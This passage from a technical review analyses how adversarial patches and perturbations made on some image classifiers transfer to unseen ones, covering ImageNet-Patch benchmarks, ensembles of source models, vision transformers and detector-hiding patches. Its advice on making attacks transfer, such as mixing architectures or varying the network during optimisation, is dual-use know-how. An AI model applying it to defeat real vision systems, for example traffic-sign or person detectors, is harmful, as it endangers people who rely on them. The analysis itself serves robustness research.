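| Adversarially trained | 53.5–64.1 | 38.5–49.5 | 0.3–0.5 | 1.7–2.6 | 3.4–5.1 |
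| Built to cope with distortions | 56.6–76.9 | 19.1–63.2 | 2.0–9.3 | 10.4–24.1 | 18.1–33.0 |
| Trained on extra data | 73.5–83.8 | 50.7–77.4 | 0.8–10.4 | 7.3–35.7 | 12.5–49.1 |

Adversarially trained models learn from perturbed images so that they resist such changes. The models built to cope with distortions have training or design features meant to help with ordinary changes such as blur or a shifted image.

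On average, the three source models gave the target label for 43% of the images, and the three unseen models with standard training gave it for 7%. Random guessing among the 1,000 labels would give the target label 0.1% of the time. The targeted attack therefore transferred to the unseen models, but it succeeded only about a sixth as often as on the source models.

The three adversarially trained models almost never predicted the target label. All are versions of ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as the source model, ResNet18, so the shared architecture did not lead to targeted transfer here.

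The largest drop in accuracy on the 12 unseen models, from 56.6% to 19.1%, was on a network from the group built to cope with distortions. This network was designed to respond consistently when the picture shifts. Its accuracy without a patch is almost the same as AlexNet's, so it may be a modified AlexNet, although Pintor and colleagues do not name its architecture. If so, the result shows transfer to a variant of a source model.

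Training on extra data did not reliably protect models. One of the three models trained this way lost 6 points of accuracy and gave the target label for 0.8% of the images. Another lost 23 points and gave the target label for 10.4%, about as often as Inception v3 did.

### Why accuracy and targeted success give different pictures

GoogLeNet's accuracy fell by 22.8 percentage points, but it gave the target label for only 9.0% of the images. Even if it had classified all of those images correctly without the patch, they would account for only 9.0 points of the fall. At least 13.8 points must therefore come from images that changed from the correct label to a wrong label other than the target. For MobileNet, the same calculation gives at least 17.9 of 19.6 points. Most of the accuracy loss in these two models was therefore untargeted, although the patch was optimised to produce a particular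 label.

The top-five and top-ten columns show part of the reason. On GoogLeNet, the target was among the ten most likely labels for 48.2% of the images but came first for only 9.0%. Random guessing would put it in the top ten 1% of the time. The patch usually raised GoogLeNet's score for the target label, but not above the scores of all other labels. The linear example in the previous section would predict this result for a patch that raises the target score on an unseen model without reaching the threshold.

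A patch can also lower the probability of the correct label without raising the target's probability enough. It may hide part of the object or resemble a class similar to the target. ImageNet has separate classes for computer keyboards and typewriter keyboards, so an unseen model could classify the "typewriter keyboard" patch as a computer keyboard. The targeted attack would then fail, but it would count as a successful untargeted attack. Pintor and colleagues do not tabulate which other labels the models gave, so it is unclear how often this happened.

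On SqueezeNet, by contrast, targeted success exceeded the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 48.6 points, but the model gave the target label for 61.0% of the images. The patch must also have changed the labels of images that SqueezeNet had already misclassified, which adds to targeted success without lowering accuracy.

Across all 127 models, the correlation between accuracy under attack and targeted success was −0.44. It shrank to −0.11 when Pintor and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the true label was in the model's top ten, and an attack as successful if the attacker's label was. A model's accuracy under attack is therefore a poor guide to whether the patch makes it predict the attacker's label.

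### How much harm comes from covering the picture

Any object of the same size would cause some of the accuracy loss. To check this, Pintor and colleagues repeated the test with random patches. The correlation between a model's accuracy with and without a patch was 0.99 for the random patches and 0.85 for the optimised ones.

Random patches thus had almost the same effect on any two models of equal accuracy, while the optimised patches reduced some models' accuracy more than others'. This variation must come from what the optimised patches display, since both sets cover the same area. But the correlation does not measure the average loss, and would still be 1 if random patches lowered every model's accuracy by exactly 20 points. Pintor and colleagues show the accuracies under random patches only in a plot, so readers cannot calculate exactly how much of the loss comes from covering the image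 and how much from transfer.

Covering 5% of the picture is unlikely to account for most of the 20 to 28 points lost by the unseen models with standard training, judging by a different experiment. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, divided pictures into 196 squares and applied severe versions of 15 ordinary corruptions to some of them. When they corrupted 32 squares, or 16% of the area, ResNet50 misclassified only 3.7% of the pictures it had previously got right. The comparison is rough, and a solid patch may do more harm, because these corruptions leave some of the content visible and the squares were scattered.

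The patches' effect on the adversarially trained models is harder to judge. These models lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy, which Pintor and colleagues take as evidence that the patches can cause untargeted mistakes on them. But the models almost never gave the target label, so more of their loss could come from the patch covering part of the picture. Pintor and colleagues did find that these models lost less than others of similar accuracy.

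A patch's effect also depends on its position. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ImageNet-Patch patches at many positions and counted how often a previously correct answer became wrong. The "plate" patch changed 39% of ResNet-50's correct answers at random positions, and 46% when pasted over the object, which a separate program had located. Hiding the object may add to the damage, or the classifier may respond more strongly to the patch in those positions. Kimhi et al. did not test a random patch in the same places, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

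Kimhi and colleagues also report the share of pictures for which at least one patch position fools ResNet-50. This share is 84% for the "plate" patch and still 69% when they shrink the patch to 10 by 10 pixels (0.2% of the picture). Both figures are best cases from thousands of positions. Some pictures lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any change in the right spot will alter the classification, so without a control the figures are weak evidence of transfer.

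### The same patches on newer networks

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested the ten patches, unchanged, on ten classifiers, including the three source models. They used 5,000 pictures from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Most models were more accurate on these pictures than on those of Pintor and colleagues, so the figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. The table gives Kumar and Agarwal's results for the seven unseen models, in per cent. The last column shows results with random (Gaussian) noise added to the patched pictures.

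| Unseen classifier | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy under attack | Targeted success | Targeted success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 46.5 | 11.7 | 39.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 76.5 | 47.4 | 10.9 | 31.7 |
| Xception | 74.9 | 38.9 | 8.3 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 60.9 | 7.0 | 27.7 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 4.5 | 30.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 82.7 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7 | 83.7 | 0.7 | 8.9 |

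The first five are convolutional networks and behaved much like the unseen standard models in the original test. They lost 22 to 36 points of accuracy, and targeted success ranged from 4.5% to 11.7%. ResNet-50 gave the target label less often than VGG-16, GoogLeNet and Xception, although it belongs to the same family as the source model ResNet18.

Adding noise raised targeted success on every unseen model, and almost sevenfold on MobileNet-V2. Noise may obscure the real object more than it obscures the boldly coloured patch, so that even a weak push towards the target label is enough to decide the prediction. Kumar and Agarwal conclude that tests on clean pictures understate how effective patches can be. Their accuracy figures support this less well than their targeted success rates, because they do not report how far noise alone lowers accuracy. Targeted success is easier to interpret, since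 noise alone would not obviously favour the attacker's label.

### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small square tiles and turn each into a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then determines how much each tile draws on the others. Papers usually call the tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches.

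The ImageNet-Patch patches barely affected these two transformers, which each lost between 2 and 2.5 points of accuracy. Pasting a brightly coloured square over 5% of the picture therefore did little harm in itself.

Transformers are vulnerable to patches made for them, so the low transfer found by Kumar and Agarwal does not mean that transformers resist patches in general. Gu and colleagues compared DeiT-small, a vision transformer, with a ResNet50 of similar size that they had trained with the same settings. They optimised a separate patch for each picture and each model, with full access to the model. Patches that replaced one tile of 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5% of the picture, fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of pictures and ResNet50 on 30.6%. Patches that replaced four tiles fooled them on 100% and 87.2% of pictures respectively.

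The order reversed with ordinary corruptions. When Gu and colleagues corrupted 96 of the 196 tiles, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the pictures and ResNet50 18.2%. They attribute both results to attention. A transformer can give little weight to a damaged tile, but an optimiser with access to the model can design a tile that draws attention away from the object. They checked this by locating the pixel to which each model's output was most sensitive. On DeiT-small this pixel lay inside a one-tile patch in 8.3% of cases, compared with 0.17% on ResNet50.

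This may explain why the ImageNet-Patch patches failed on transformers. Their source models were all convolutional, so the optimisation did not reward patches for attracting a transformer's attention. ViT-B/16 may respond to them much as it does to ordinary damage to a few tiles. No experiment has tested this explanation directly on these patches, and the two attacks differ in other ways. Gu and colleagues fitted each patch to one picture and aligned it with the tiles, while the ImageNet-Patch patches have to work on any picture and at positions chosen without regard to the tiles. Gu and colleagues left universal patches out of their study because such patches very rarely fool models when they cover a single tile.

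Perturbations transfer more easily than patches from convolutional networks to transformers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) optimised perturbations jointly on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of images against each of these models, 32.2% against a vision transformer (ViT) and 65.3% against Swin. A perturbation changes every tile of the image, so a transformer cannot remove its effect by giving little weight to a few tiles. The attack was also much stronger on its source models than the ImageNet-Patch patches were on theirs, and three of its four source models were more accurate than any used for ImageNet-Patch.

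Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report much higher success with patches. They adapted four vision transformers to decide whether a picture shows a person, and their patches hid the person from the classifier in 40.04% to 99.97% of cases, depending on the model. They describe this as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. But they list a separate number of optimisation steps for each transformer, which indicates that they made each patch on the model it attacked. If so, they transferred the method for making patches rather than any finished patch.

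Cools and colleagues show one picture where a patch made for one transformer lowered another's confidence from 99.35% to 30.28%. The two transformers have the same architecture and differ in their original training data, so even this example does not show transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. The patches in the tests measured 30% to 60% of the picture. Cools and colleagues leave a comparison with random noise to future work, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from covering the person.

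By contrast, *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that a patch trained on one segmentation model is "practically only useful for that model" and that the attacks do not carry over well between convolutional networks and transformers. Segmentation models label every pixel of a street scene, and patches made on convolutional networks mostly changed the labels of nearby pixels. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because a segmentation model can make local mistakes and still label the rest of the scene correctly, while a classifier gives one answer for the whole picture.

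### Old source models and a single patch size

The weak targeted transfer of the ImageNet-Patch patches may reflect the choice of source models as much as a limit on joint optimisation. The source architectures date from 2012 to 2016. AlexNet and SqueezeNet classify fewer than 60% of the test pictures correctly, so they may rely on different features from more accurate networks. There were also only three source models, and a dissimilar one such as a transformer might have helped more than another convolutional network. Neither Pintor and colleagues nor Kumar and Agarwal tested a patch optimised on both convolutional networks and transformers, so the near-zero targeted success on ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny applies only to patches made on convolutional networks.

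The patches were not especially effective on their own source models either. AlexNet gave the target label for only a quarter of the images, even though its gradients were used in every step of the optimisation. A patch that works poorly on a source model is unlikely to work well on an unseen one. The cause may be the patches' small area, optimising for three models at once, or using only 20 training images, but Pintor and colleagues varied none of these.

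Since Brown and colleagues found that patches need to be large to work reliably on an unseen model, the fixed size of 50 by 50 pixels is a serious restriction. When Kimhi and colleagues shrank the "plate" patch to 25 by 25 pixels, a quarter of its original area, the share of ResNet-50's correct answers that it changed fell from 39% to 19%. The share fell from 48% to 35% on MobileNet-V2 and from 36% to 11% on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Shrinking a finished patch also removes fine detail, so a patch optimised at the smaller size might do better. They did not enlarge the patches, so the results do not show how much targeted success a patch optimised on the same three source models could achieve if it covered 10% or 20% of the picture.

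Ten patches are also a small sample of what joint optimisation can produce, and averaging over them hides differences between patches. At full size and random positions, the "plate" patch changed 57% of the correct answers of ResNet-18, a source model, and the "electric guitar" patch changed 44%. On MobileNet-V2, both changed 48%. The most harmful patch on one model may therefore not be the most harmful on another, and different target labels could have given noticeably different results.

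Researchers have also begun to test defences on the ten patches. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025), for example, uses them to evaluate a program that detects patches in pictures. Results on a fixed set may not extend to new patches. Kumar and Agarwal trained detectors on ImageNet pictures containing one of the ten patches. Their best detector was 99% accurate on the patch it was trained on, but the best result on the other nine was about 77%.

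Pintor and colleagues describe their benchmark as a quick, approximate check and recommend attacking a model directly to measure its robustness accurately. A high success rate on an unseen model shows that the model is vulnerable, but a model with a low rate may still be vulnerable to patches other than these ten.

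## Experiments that vary the number of source models

Liu and colleagues (2016) directly compared using one source model with using several, though they used perturbations instead of patches. They chose 100 photographs that five ImageNet classifiers all classified correctly, and gave each a target label far in meaning from its true label. They then optimised perturbations against one or four of the classifiers and tested them on the rest.

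### One source model against four

With one source model, the other models gave the target label for at most 4% of the photographs. With four source models, the fifth model gave it for 11% to 46%. The typical change to a colour value was also larger with four source models, at about 30 units on the 255-unit scale compared with about 23 with one. To test whether larger changes transfer better by themselves, Liu and colleagues (2016) repeated the one-model attack with changes of about 31 units. The highest rate rose only to 5%, so the larger changes do not explain the gap.

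The table gives their results in per cent. Each unseen model has four possible sources when only one source model is used, so the columns for one source model show a range. The targeted columns compare attacks with changes of about 30 units.

| Unseen model | Target label, one source | Target label, four sources | Accuracy after untargeted attack, one source | Accuracy after untargeted attack, four sources |
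|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–5 | 38 | 19–39 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2 | 43 | 13–38 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0–2 | 46 | 17–34 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 1–2 | 24 | 19–21 | 6 |
| GoogLeNet | 0–1 | 11 | 5–18 | 5 |

Targeted success averaged 1.5% with one source model and 32% with four. Even when success only required the target label to be among an unseen model's five most likely labels, the one-model perturbations succeeded on at most 10% of the photographs, compared with 32% to 88% for the four-model perturbations.

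The four-model perturbations were weaker on their own source models, which gave the target label for 63% to 99% of the photographs, compared with 97% to 99% for the one-model perturbations on theirs. The toy example in the theory section shows the same trade-off.

Part of the gain may come from similar architectures among the source and unseen models. The three highest rates in the table are for unseen ResNets, and in each case two of the four source models were also ResNets. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no closely related source model, gave the target label less often. But similarity alone had little effect, since a perturbation made on one ResNet gave the target label on another in at most 5% of cases.

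Extra source models also made no difference to targeted attacks that take a single step along the gradient, probably because moving an image in any one direction leads to only a few of the possible labels.

Untargeted attacks have much less need for several source models, since perturbations made on one model already transfer well. Perturbations made on four models reduced an unseen model's accuracy to 6% or less, with changes of about 17 units instead of the 23 for those made on one model. Perturbations made on VGG-16 alone reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 5%, the same as those made on four models, but needed the larger changes.

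These results refute the claim that perturbations need several source models to transfer at all. They are more consistent with the claim that targeted transfer needs several. If an attack counts as successful when at least 10% of the photographs get the target label, all of the four-model attacks succeeded and none of the one-model attacks did. However, the one-model attacks did not average over shifted and resized pictures, which can partly make up for having a single source model.

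### Patches made on six models

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAAP*, used a similar design with patches against palmprint recognition, which identifies people by the lines and ridges of their palms. They attacked seven models, of which four were general convolutional networks and three were designed for palmprints. In one test they made a patch on one model and tried it on each of the others. In another they made a patch on six models and tried it on the seventh.

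They ran both tests with four methods: PGD, a standard gradient method; CSPA, an earlier method that makes cross-shaped patches; and square and cross-shaped versions of their own method, CAAP. The square CAAP patch covers about 4% of the picture, and the cross has a similar area. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of patches made on the other six models.

| Unseen model | PGD | CSPA | CAAP, square | CAAP, cross |
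|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 22.2 | 43.8 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 30.2 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 73.5 | 84.8 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| VGG-16 | 87.1 | 96.3 | 99.2 | 89.5 |
| CompNet (palmprint) | 12.2 | 97.0 | 61.0 | 98.7 |
| CCNet (palmprint) | 0.2 | 41.5 | 8.0 | 79.3 |
| CO3Net (palmprint) | 13.6 | 96.6 | 72.5 | 96.7 |

Using six source models did not guarantee transfer. All four methods used the same six, yet their success rates on CCNet ranged from 0.2% to 79.3%. Patch shape mattered a great deal on CCNet, where the two versions of CAAP differed by 71 points. A cross of the same area reaches across more of the palm, so it interrupts more of the long lines that palmprint models rely on.

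The table cannot show how much the additional source models helped. Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss how the methods rank within each test, but not how much the rate on each unseen model rose with six source models instead of one.

Their results allow one indirect comparison for ResNet-18. PGD patches made on ResNet-18 itself fooled it in at most 28.6% of cases, across three datasets and both targeted and untargeted attacks, while the PGD patch made jointly on the six other models fooled it in 73.5%. The joint patch may have done better only because the direct attack was badly optimised. On the dataset where the direct attack reached 28.6%, an older patch method fooled ResNet-18 in every case.

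CAAP also differs from an ordinary universal patch in two ways. First, the pattern is the same for every palm, but a small network adjusts its position, angle, size and contrast to suit each picture. This adjustment accounts for most of the method's strength. When Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked the three palmprint models directly, success ranged from 36% to 64% with a basic version and from 90% to 98% once they added the adjustment. Second, CAAP's optimisation also uses gradients from an auxiliary network that they trained on palmprints. By the definition used here, that network is also a source model, so a CAAP patch made on "one model" has two source models.

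### From one model to 64

Liu and colleagues (2024) varied the number of source models from 1 to 64, a wide enough range to test whether the gain from using four or six models instead of one continues as the number grows. They selected the models at random from a pool of 64 classifiers in 26 architecture families, including convolutional networks and transformers. They made targeted perturbations against each selection and tested them on seven unseen classifiers from families such as Swin and ConvNeXt. The perturbations could change each colour value by at most 8 units. The experiments used 100 photographs and five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird).

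Success on the unseen models rose roughly in line with

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of source models and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. Under this rule, every doubling of $T$ adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 1 model to 2 helps as much as going from 32 to 64, although the second step takes 32 extra models instead of one. If success rose by 30 points between 1 and 64 models, for instance, each of the six doublings would add 5 points.

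The slope $\alpha$ depended on the unseen model's architecture, while $C$ also varied with the target label and the attack's settings. With few source models, results varied widely depending on which models were randomly selected, so a single comparison between one source model and two could easily mislead.

The rule is a convenient summary of the data, but it cannot hold for every $T$ because no success rate can exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues (2024) had to reduce the permitted change to 2 units, because otherwise success soon reached 100% and the trend disappeared. The fit is also approximate. The average squared errors they report for targeted attacks correspond to a typical error of 5 to 6 percentage points, so a somewhat different curve might fit equally well.

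Liu and colleagues (2024) also found that using many ordinary source models raised success against defended models, by more than 20% on adversarially trained models and by more than 70% on a model that cleans its input with a trained filter. The ImageNet-Patch patches, made on three models, almost never produced the target label on adversarially trained networks. More source models might have improved that result, but Liu and colleagues fitted a separate perturbation to each photograph, so their study does not show that the same rule holds for universal patches.

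### When averaged gradients cancel

The gain also depended on how the attack combined its source models. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that with MI-FGSM, a common method, the average gradient shrank as they added models. MI-FGSM averages the models' logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities), computes one gradient from the result, and adds it to a running total of earlier gradients, called momentum. The models' gradients point in such different directions that they largely cancel, a problem Liu and colleagues call gradient conflict. They conclude that with enough models the optimisation stops making progress.

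Some shrinkage is harmless, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that every model's gradient has length 1 and that the cosine between any two is $\rho$. The average of $T$ gradients then has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)\rho}{T}}$$

and its cosine with the gradient of an unseen model is $\rho$ divided by this length. The gradients that Liu and colleagues (2016) measured had average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04, so take $\rho = 0.02$. With 30 models the average gradient has length 0.23, less than a quarter of the length of one model's gradient. But its cosine with an unseen model's gradient rises from 0.02 to 0.09. The average is shorter because the private parts have cancelled, and for the same reason it points in a more useful direction. As $T$ grows further, the length approaches 0.14 and not zero, provided that the models share something.

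The length of the average gradient should not affect the size of MI-FGSM's steps either, because the method rescales each gradient before adding it to the running total and then uses only the sign of each component. If conflict slows the attack, it is more likely because the direction of a small average gradient changes erratically between steps. The attack's success still rose with the number of source models, but less than that of methods designed to deal with the conflict.

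Two of those methods are SVRE, which Xiong and colleagues designed to reduce the variation between the models' gradients, and the common weakness attack (CWA), which searches for changes that all the source models are vulnerable to. The version of CWA that Liu and colleagues (2024) mainly used moves the image a small step for each model in turn, with every model's gradient scaled to the same length, instead of averaging gradients at a single point. It then takes another step in the direction of the total movement. The steps for the other models tend to undo a change that helps with only one.

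Plain averaging worked well with 20 models in another study. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made untargeted perturbations with the same momentum method and also averaged logits. Average success on eight unseen models rose from 73% with four source models to 93% with 20. Two differences between the studies may explain the discrepancy. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of 16 units instead of 8, and their attack was untargeted. An untargeted attack can succeed with many different wrong labels, so it may not need as precise a direction.

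The remedies did not always help in the tests. With four source models and momentum, CWA raised average success by less than one point over plain averaging, while SVRE raised it by seven points. With a method that smooths the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image, CWA did 14 points worse than plain averaging. An attacker with only a few source models may therefore gain little from a method intended for large ensembles.

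### The total number and the number at each step

An attack on 20 models normally computes 20 gradients at every step, which takes time and memory. Yang and colleagues asked whether every step needs all the models. Their selective ensemble attack randomly selects a few models from a larger collection at each step.

The first test was small and used untargeted attacks on four defended models. Three fixed source models gave an average success rate of 30.8%. Choosing three at each step from a set of four raised it to 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%. Almost the whole gain therefore came from adding a fourth model to the set, even when only three were used at each step.

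The larger test used 20 convolutional networks and eight techniques for improving transfer. Averaged over these techniques and eight unseen models, the success rate was 82.4% with four fixed source models, 90.9% with four reselected at each step, and 95.2% with all 20 at every step. Changing the four models between steps gave about two-thirds of the gain from using all 20, with a fifth as many gradient computations.

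Momentum helps explain why using only four models at each step works. It accumulates gradients from earlier steps, so the optimiser follows an average over many models. Patch makers already treat images and placements this way, drawing a small sample at each step.

Changing the source models also improved a targeted attack. With three fixed source models, four adversarially trained models gave the target label for an average of 22.1% of images. Choosing three source models from a set of four raised this to 33.1%, and choosing two gave 30.4%. However, at least two of the unseen models were retrained versions of architectures in the source set, so they were not unrelated to the source models.

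Yang and colleagues then kept the number of models per step at four and enlarged the collection from 4 to 40. Success rose quickly up to 20 models and more slowly after that. They attribute the slowdown to saturation, but the attack had only ten steps, which may also have contributed. By their formula, choosing four models at each step would use about 18 different models from a collection of 20, but only about 26 from a collection of 40. Optimising a universal patch usually takes far more steps. Over the 5,000 rounds that Pintor and colleagues used, the same procedure would use each of 40 models about 500 times.

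### Number or diversity

The number of source models and their diversity usually rise together. When Liu and colleagues (2024) drew more models at random from their 64, they also drew from more architecture families, so their results don't separate the effect of number from that of diversity. Yang and colleagues compared sets of equal size. The table shows the average success of untargeted perturbations made with momentum on four source models. The averages cover six unseen models and leave out VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, which were among the source models in two of the sets.

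| Four source models | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| All VGG | 55.2 |
| All ResNet | 65.6 |
| All DPN | 67.4 |
| All DenseNet | 69.9 |
| One from each family | 71.9 |

The mixed set did best, but it beat the set of four DenseNets by only 2 points. The best and worst single-family sets differed by about 15 points, so choosing a good family mattered more than mixing families, at least among these convolutional networks. If an attacker did not know which family was best, a mixed set would be the safer choice, since it beat the average of the single-family sets by 7 points.

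Extra models from the same family still helped. When Yang and colleagues added a fourth ResNet to a set of three, average success on all eight test models rose by about 5 points, as much as when they added a fourth model to the mixed set. In the toy example where the parts private to each model are identical, adding copies gives no gain, so the networks in a family must differ enough for averaging to remove some of what is specific to each one.

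Architecture mattered more when the unseen model was a transformer. Yang and colleagues started with three convolutional source models (ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11) and added a fourth model. The table gives the success rate (%) of untargeted attacks on one convolutional network and two transformers.

| Fourth source model | DPN-131 (convolutional) | DeiT-B (transformer) | PiT-B (transformer) |
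|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 58.8 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 97.5 | 63.7 | 69.9 |
| DenseNet-201 (convolutional) | 97.3 | 66.9 | 73.8 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 95.9 | 84.4 | 77.9 |
| CaiT-S (transformer) | 96.1 | 93.8 | 84.0 |

Adding a fourth convolutional network to the source models raised success on DeiT-B by 5 to 8 points, while adding a transformer instead raised it by 26 to 35. On DPN-131 the convolutional network helped more, although there was little room for improvement. The benefit seems to come more from including a source model that resembles the unseen one than from diversity itself. Diversity helps an attacker who doesn't know the target, because a varied set is more likely to contain such a model. The ImageNet-Patch patches therefore plausibly failed on transformers because their source models were all convolutional, though a perturbation that covers the whole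 image may benefit more from an added transformer than a small patch would.

It is harder to show that diversity can be measured in advance. Yang and colleagues measured it by the cosine between models' gradients, where a lower cosine means more diversity. The average cosine was 0.0062 for their set of three models and 0.0055 for their set of four. Both sets were almost perfectly diverse by this measure, so it is hard to see how such a small difference could explain the 4-point gain in success.

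Other improvements to an attack can replace additional source models. In tests by Yang and colleagues, plain momentum with 20 source models at every step had an average success rate of 93.2%. A method that favours image changes that still work when altered slightly reached 92.9% with only four. The four-model attack did not save time, because it computed gradients at many nearby versions of each image. It took 194 minutes for 1,000 images, compared with about 5 minutes for momentum with four models. But an attacker with access to few models could use more computation to make up for most of the disadvantage of having so few.

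## Patches made with one model, without optimisation, or with feedback from the target

The evidence against the strong claim comes from patches and perturbations made without ordinary joint optimisation. How strongly each experiment counts against the claim depends on whether the attack was targeted, how much the unseen model differed from the source model, and whether the experiment had a control.

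### One source model

Universal perturbations are the clearest case, although they are not patches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each one on a single network from 10,000 pictures. They went through the pictures one at a time and, whenever a picture kept its original label, added to the perturbation the smallest change that would move the picture across a decision boundary. They then clipped the perturbation so that no colour value changed by more than 10 units. In all 30 pairings of a source network with an unseen one, the perturbation changed at least 39% of labels. The six networks were all convolutional, but several had quite different designs.

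Random perturbations changed only 10% of labels on CaffeNet, the only network tested with them. The comparison is not exact, because the random perturbations had a length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 2,000, whereas changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 picture by 10 units gives a length of about 3,880. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical picture, so longer random perturbations would probably still have changed few labels.

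The attack was untargeted. GoogLeNet gave most of the perturbed pictures one of a few dominant labels, which nobody had chosen in advance. The experiment therefore refutes the strongest version of the claim for perturbations, but it did not test targeted transfer.

The evidence for patches is less clear. *BB-Patch* describes patches made on one classifier without access to its gradients. The method makes a small random change to the patch and estimates the gradient from the resulting change in the classifier's loss. The classifier still counts as a source model because the method uses its outputs. The table shows the accuracy (%) of three classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, with patches made on each of the three.

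| Patch made on | ImageNet: ResNet50 | ImageNet: VGG16 | ImageNet: MobileNet | CIFAR-10: ResNet50 | CIFAR-10: VGG16 | CIFAR-10: MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.0 | 64.1 | 68.2 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| ResNet50 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 63.0 |
| VGG16 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.2 | 52.2 | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| MobileNet | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 47.2 | 47.1 | 49.5 |

On ImageNet, the patches lowered the accuracy of unseen models by 28 to 34 points, compared with 20 to 28 points for the jointly optimised ImageNet-Patch patches on unseen standard models. However, *BB-Patch* does not report the size of the patches or include a control. A patch that exploits one model's weaknesses should harm that model most, but all nine accuracies are within 2 points of each other. Much of the drop could therefore come from the patches covering part of the image.

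The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence of transfer. VGG16, which was not used to make either patch, had an accuracy of 63.8% with the patch made on ResNet50 but only 47.1% with the one made on MobileNet. If the two patches were the same size, this difference of 17 points must come from their colours, because both covered the same amount of the picture.

*BB-Patch* also tests patches made on one classifier with the gradient method of Brown and colleagues and then tried on others, a comparison missing from their original experiment. With these patches, unseen ImageNet models had an accuracy of 30% to 39%, about the same as with the patches made without gradients. Here too, the experiment measured accuracy and had no control.

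Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, made untargeted patches for traffic signs. They trained four classifiers on the same collection of signs and attacked each with a coloured ring along the sign's edge. The ring covered less than 10% of the picture on average. A small network generated a new ring for each picture, so these patches are not universal.

The attacks fooled the four source models on 80% to 92% of pictures at best. Ji and colleagues then tried only successful examples on the other classifiers, where up to 74.0% succeeded again. As a share of all pictures, that is roughly 59% to 68%, plus any that would have fooled only the unseen model.

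Patches made on ResNet18, ResNet50 and MobileNet had limited success on the fourth classifier, Gtsrb-CNN, but patches made on Gtsrb-CNN transferred to the other three. Ji and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture may explain the limited success. Those differences are the same both ways, though, so they don't by themselves explain why patches transferred better in one direction. The other three networks may share Gtsrb-CNN's weaknesses and also have others in common that it lacks.

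The researchers also printed the Gtsrb-CNN examples that transferred best and photographed them from up to 1.5 metres away. These fooled Gtsrb-CNN in 78.3% of cases and the other classifiers in 43% to 52%. All four models recognised the printed signs without the ring, so printing and photography did not cause the errors. However, the researchers did not test a plain ring. The border of a traffic sign helps to show what kind of sign it is, so covering it with any colour might cause some errors.

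### Making one network act like several

An attacker with one model can alter it during optimisation so that the patch has to work on many versions of it. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this with object detectors. Like Xiong and colleagues, it compares making an attack to training a classifier. Developers who have too few training pictures often add altered copies, and *T-SEA* extends this idea to the detector and the patch.

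They vary the pictures by slightly cropping, rotating and recolouring them. To vary the network, they use the fact that many convolutional networks consist of blocks that add a correction to their input. If $z$ is the input and $F(z)$ the correction, the altered block computes

$$z_{\text{out}} = z + c\,F(z)$$

where $c$ is 1 about half the time and a random number between 0 and 2 otherwise. The patch therefore meets a slightly different network at every step, although the weights never change. Finally, they usually cover a random part of the patch with a grey square, so that the attack cannot depend on one small area.

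They made patches that hide people from a detector and measured their effect by mean average precision (mAP), which scores how well detections match a reference. The reference was each detector's own output on unpatched pictures, so a harmless patch would score 100. The table shows the scores with YOLO v5 as the source model, where lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Variation during optimisation | Source detector | Average of seven unseen detectors |
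|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 48.3 |
| Pictures | 18.5 | 42.4 |
| Network | 12.5 | 39.4 |
| Patch | 6.8 | 32.5 |
| All three | 1.4 | 19.6 |

Each kind of variation improved transfer. Varying the pictures made the patch less effective against the source detector but more effective against the others, as averaging over models does in the toy example.

The table may overstate the contribution of these techniques. Its first row has the same scores as AdvPatch, an older method, but Huang and colleagues also made two simpler changes to AdvPatch. They reduced the step size more gradually and used a smaller patch during optimisation. They report the effect of these changes separately for patches made on YOLO v2. AdvPatch left the unseen detectors with an average score of 36.5, the two changes lowered it to 16.6, and the three kinds of variation lowered it further to 9.2. Nearly three-quarters of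 the reduction therefore came from better optimisation settings. A comparison between one source model and several can be misleading if the single-model patch is badly optimised.

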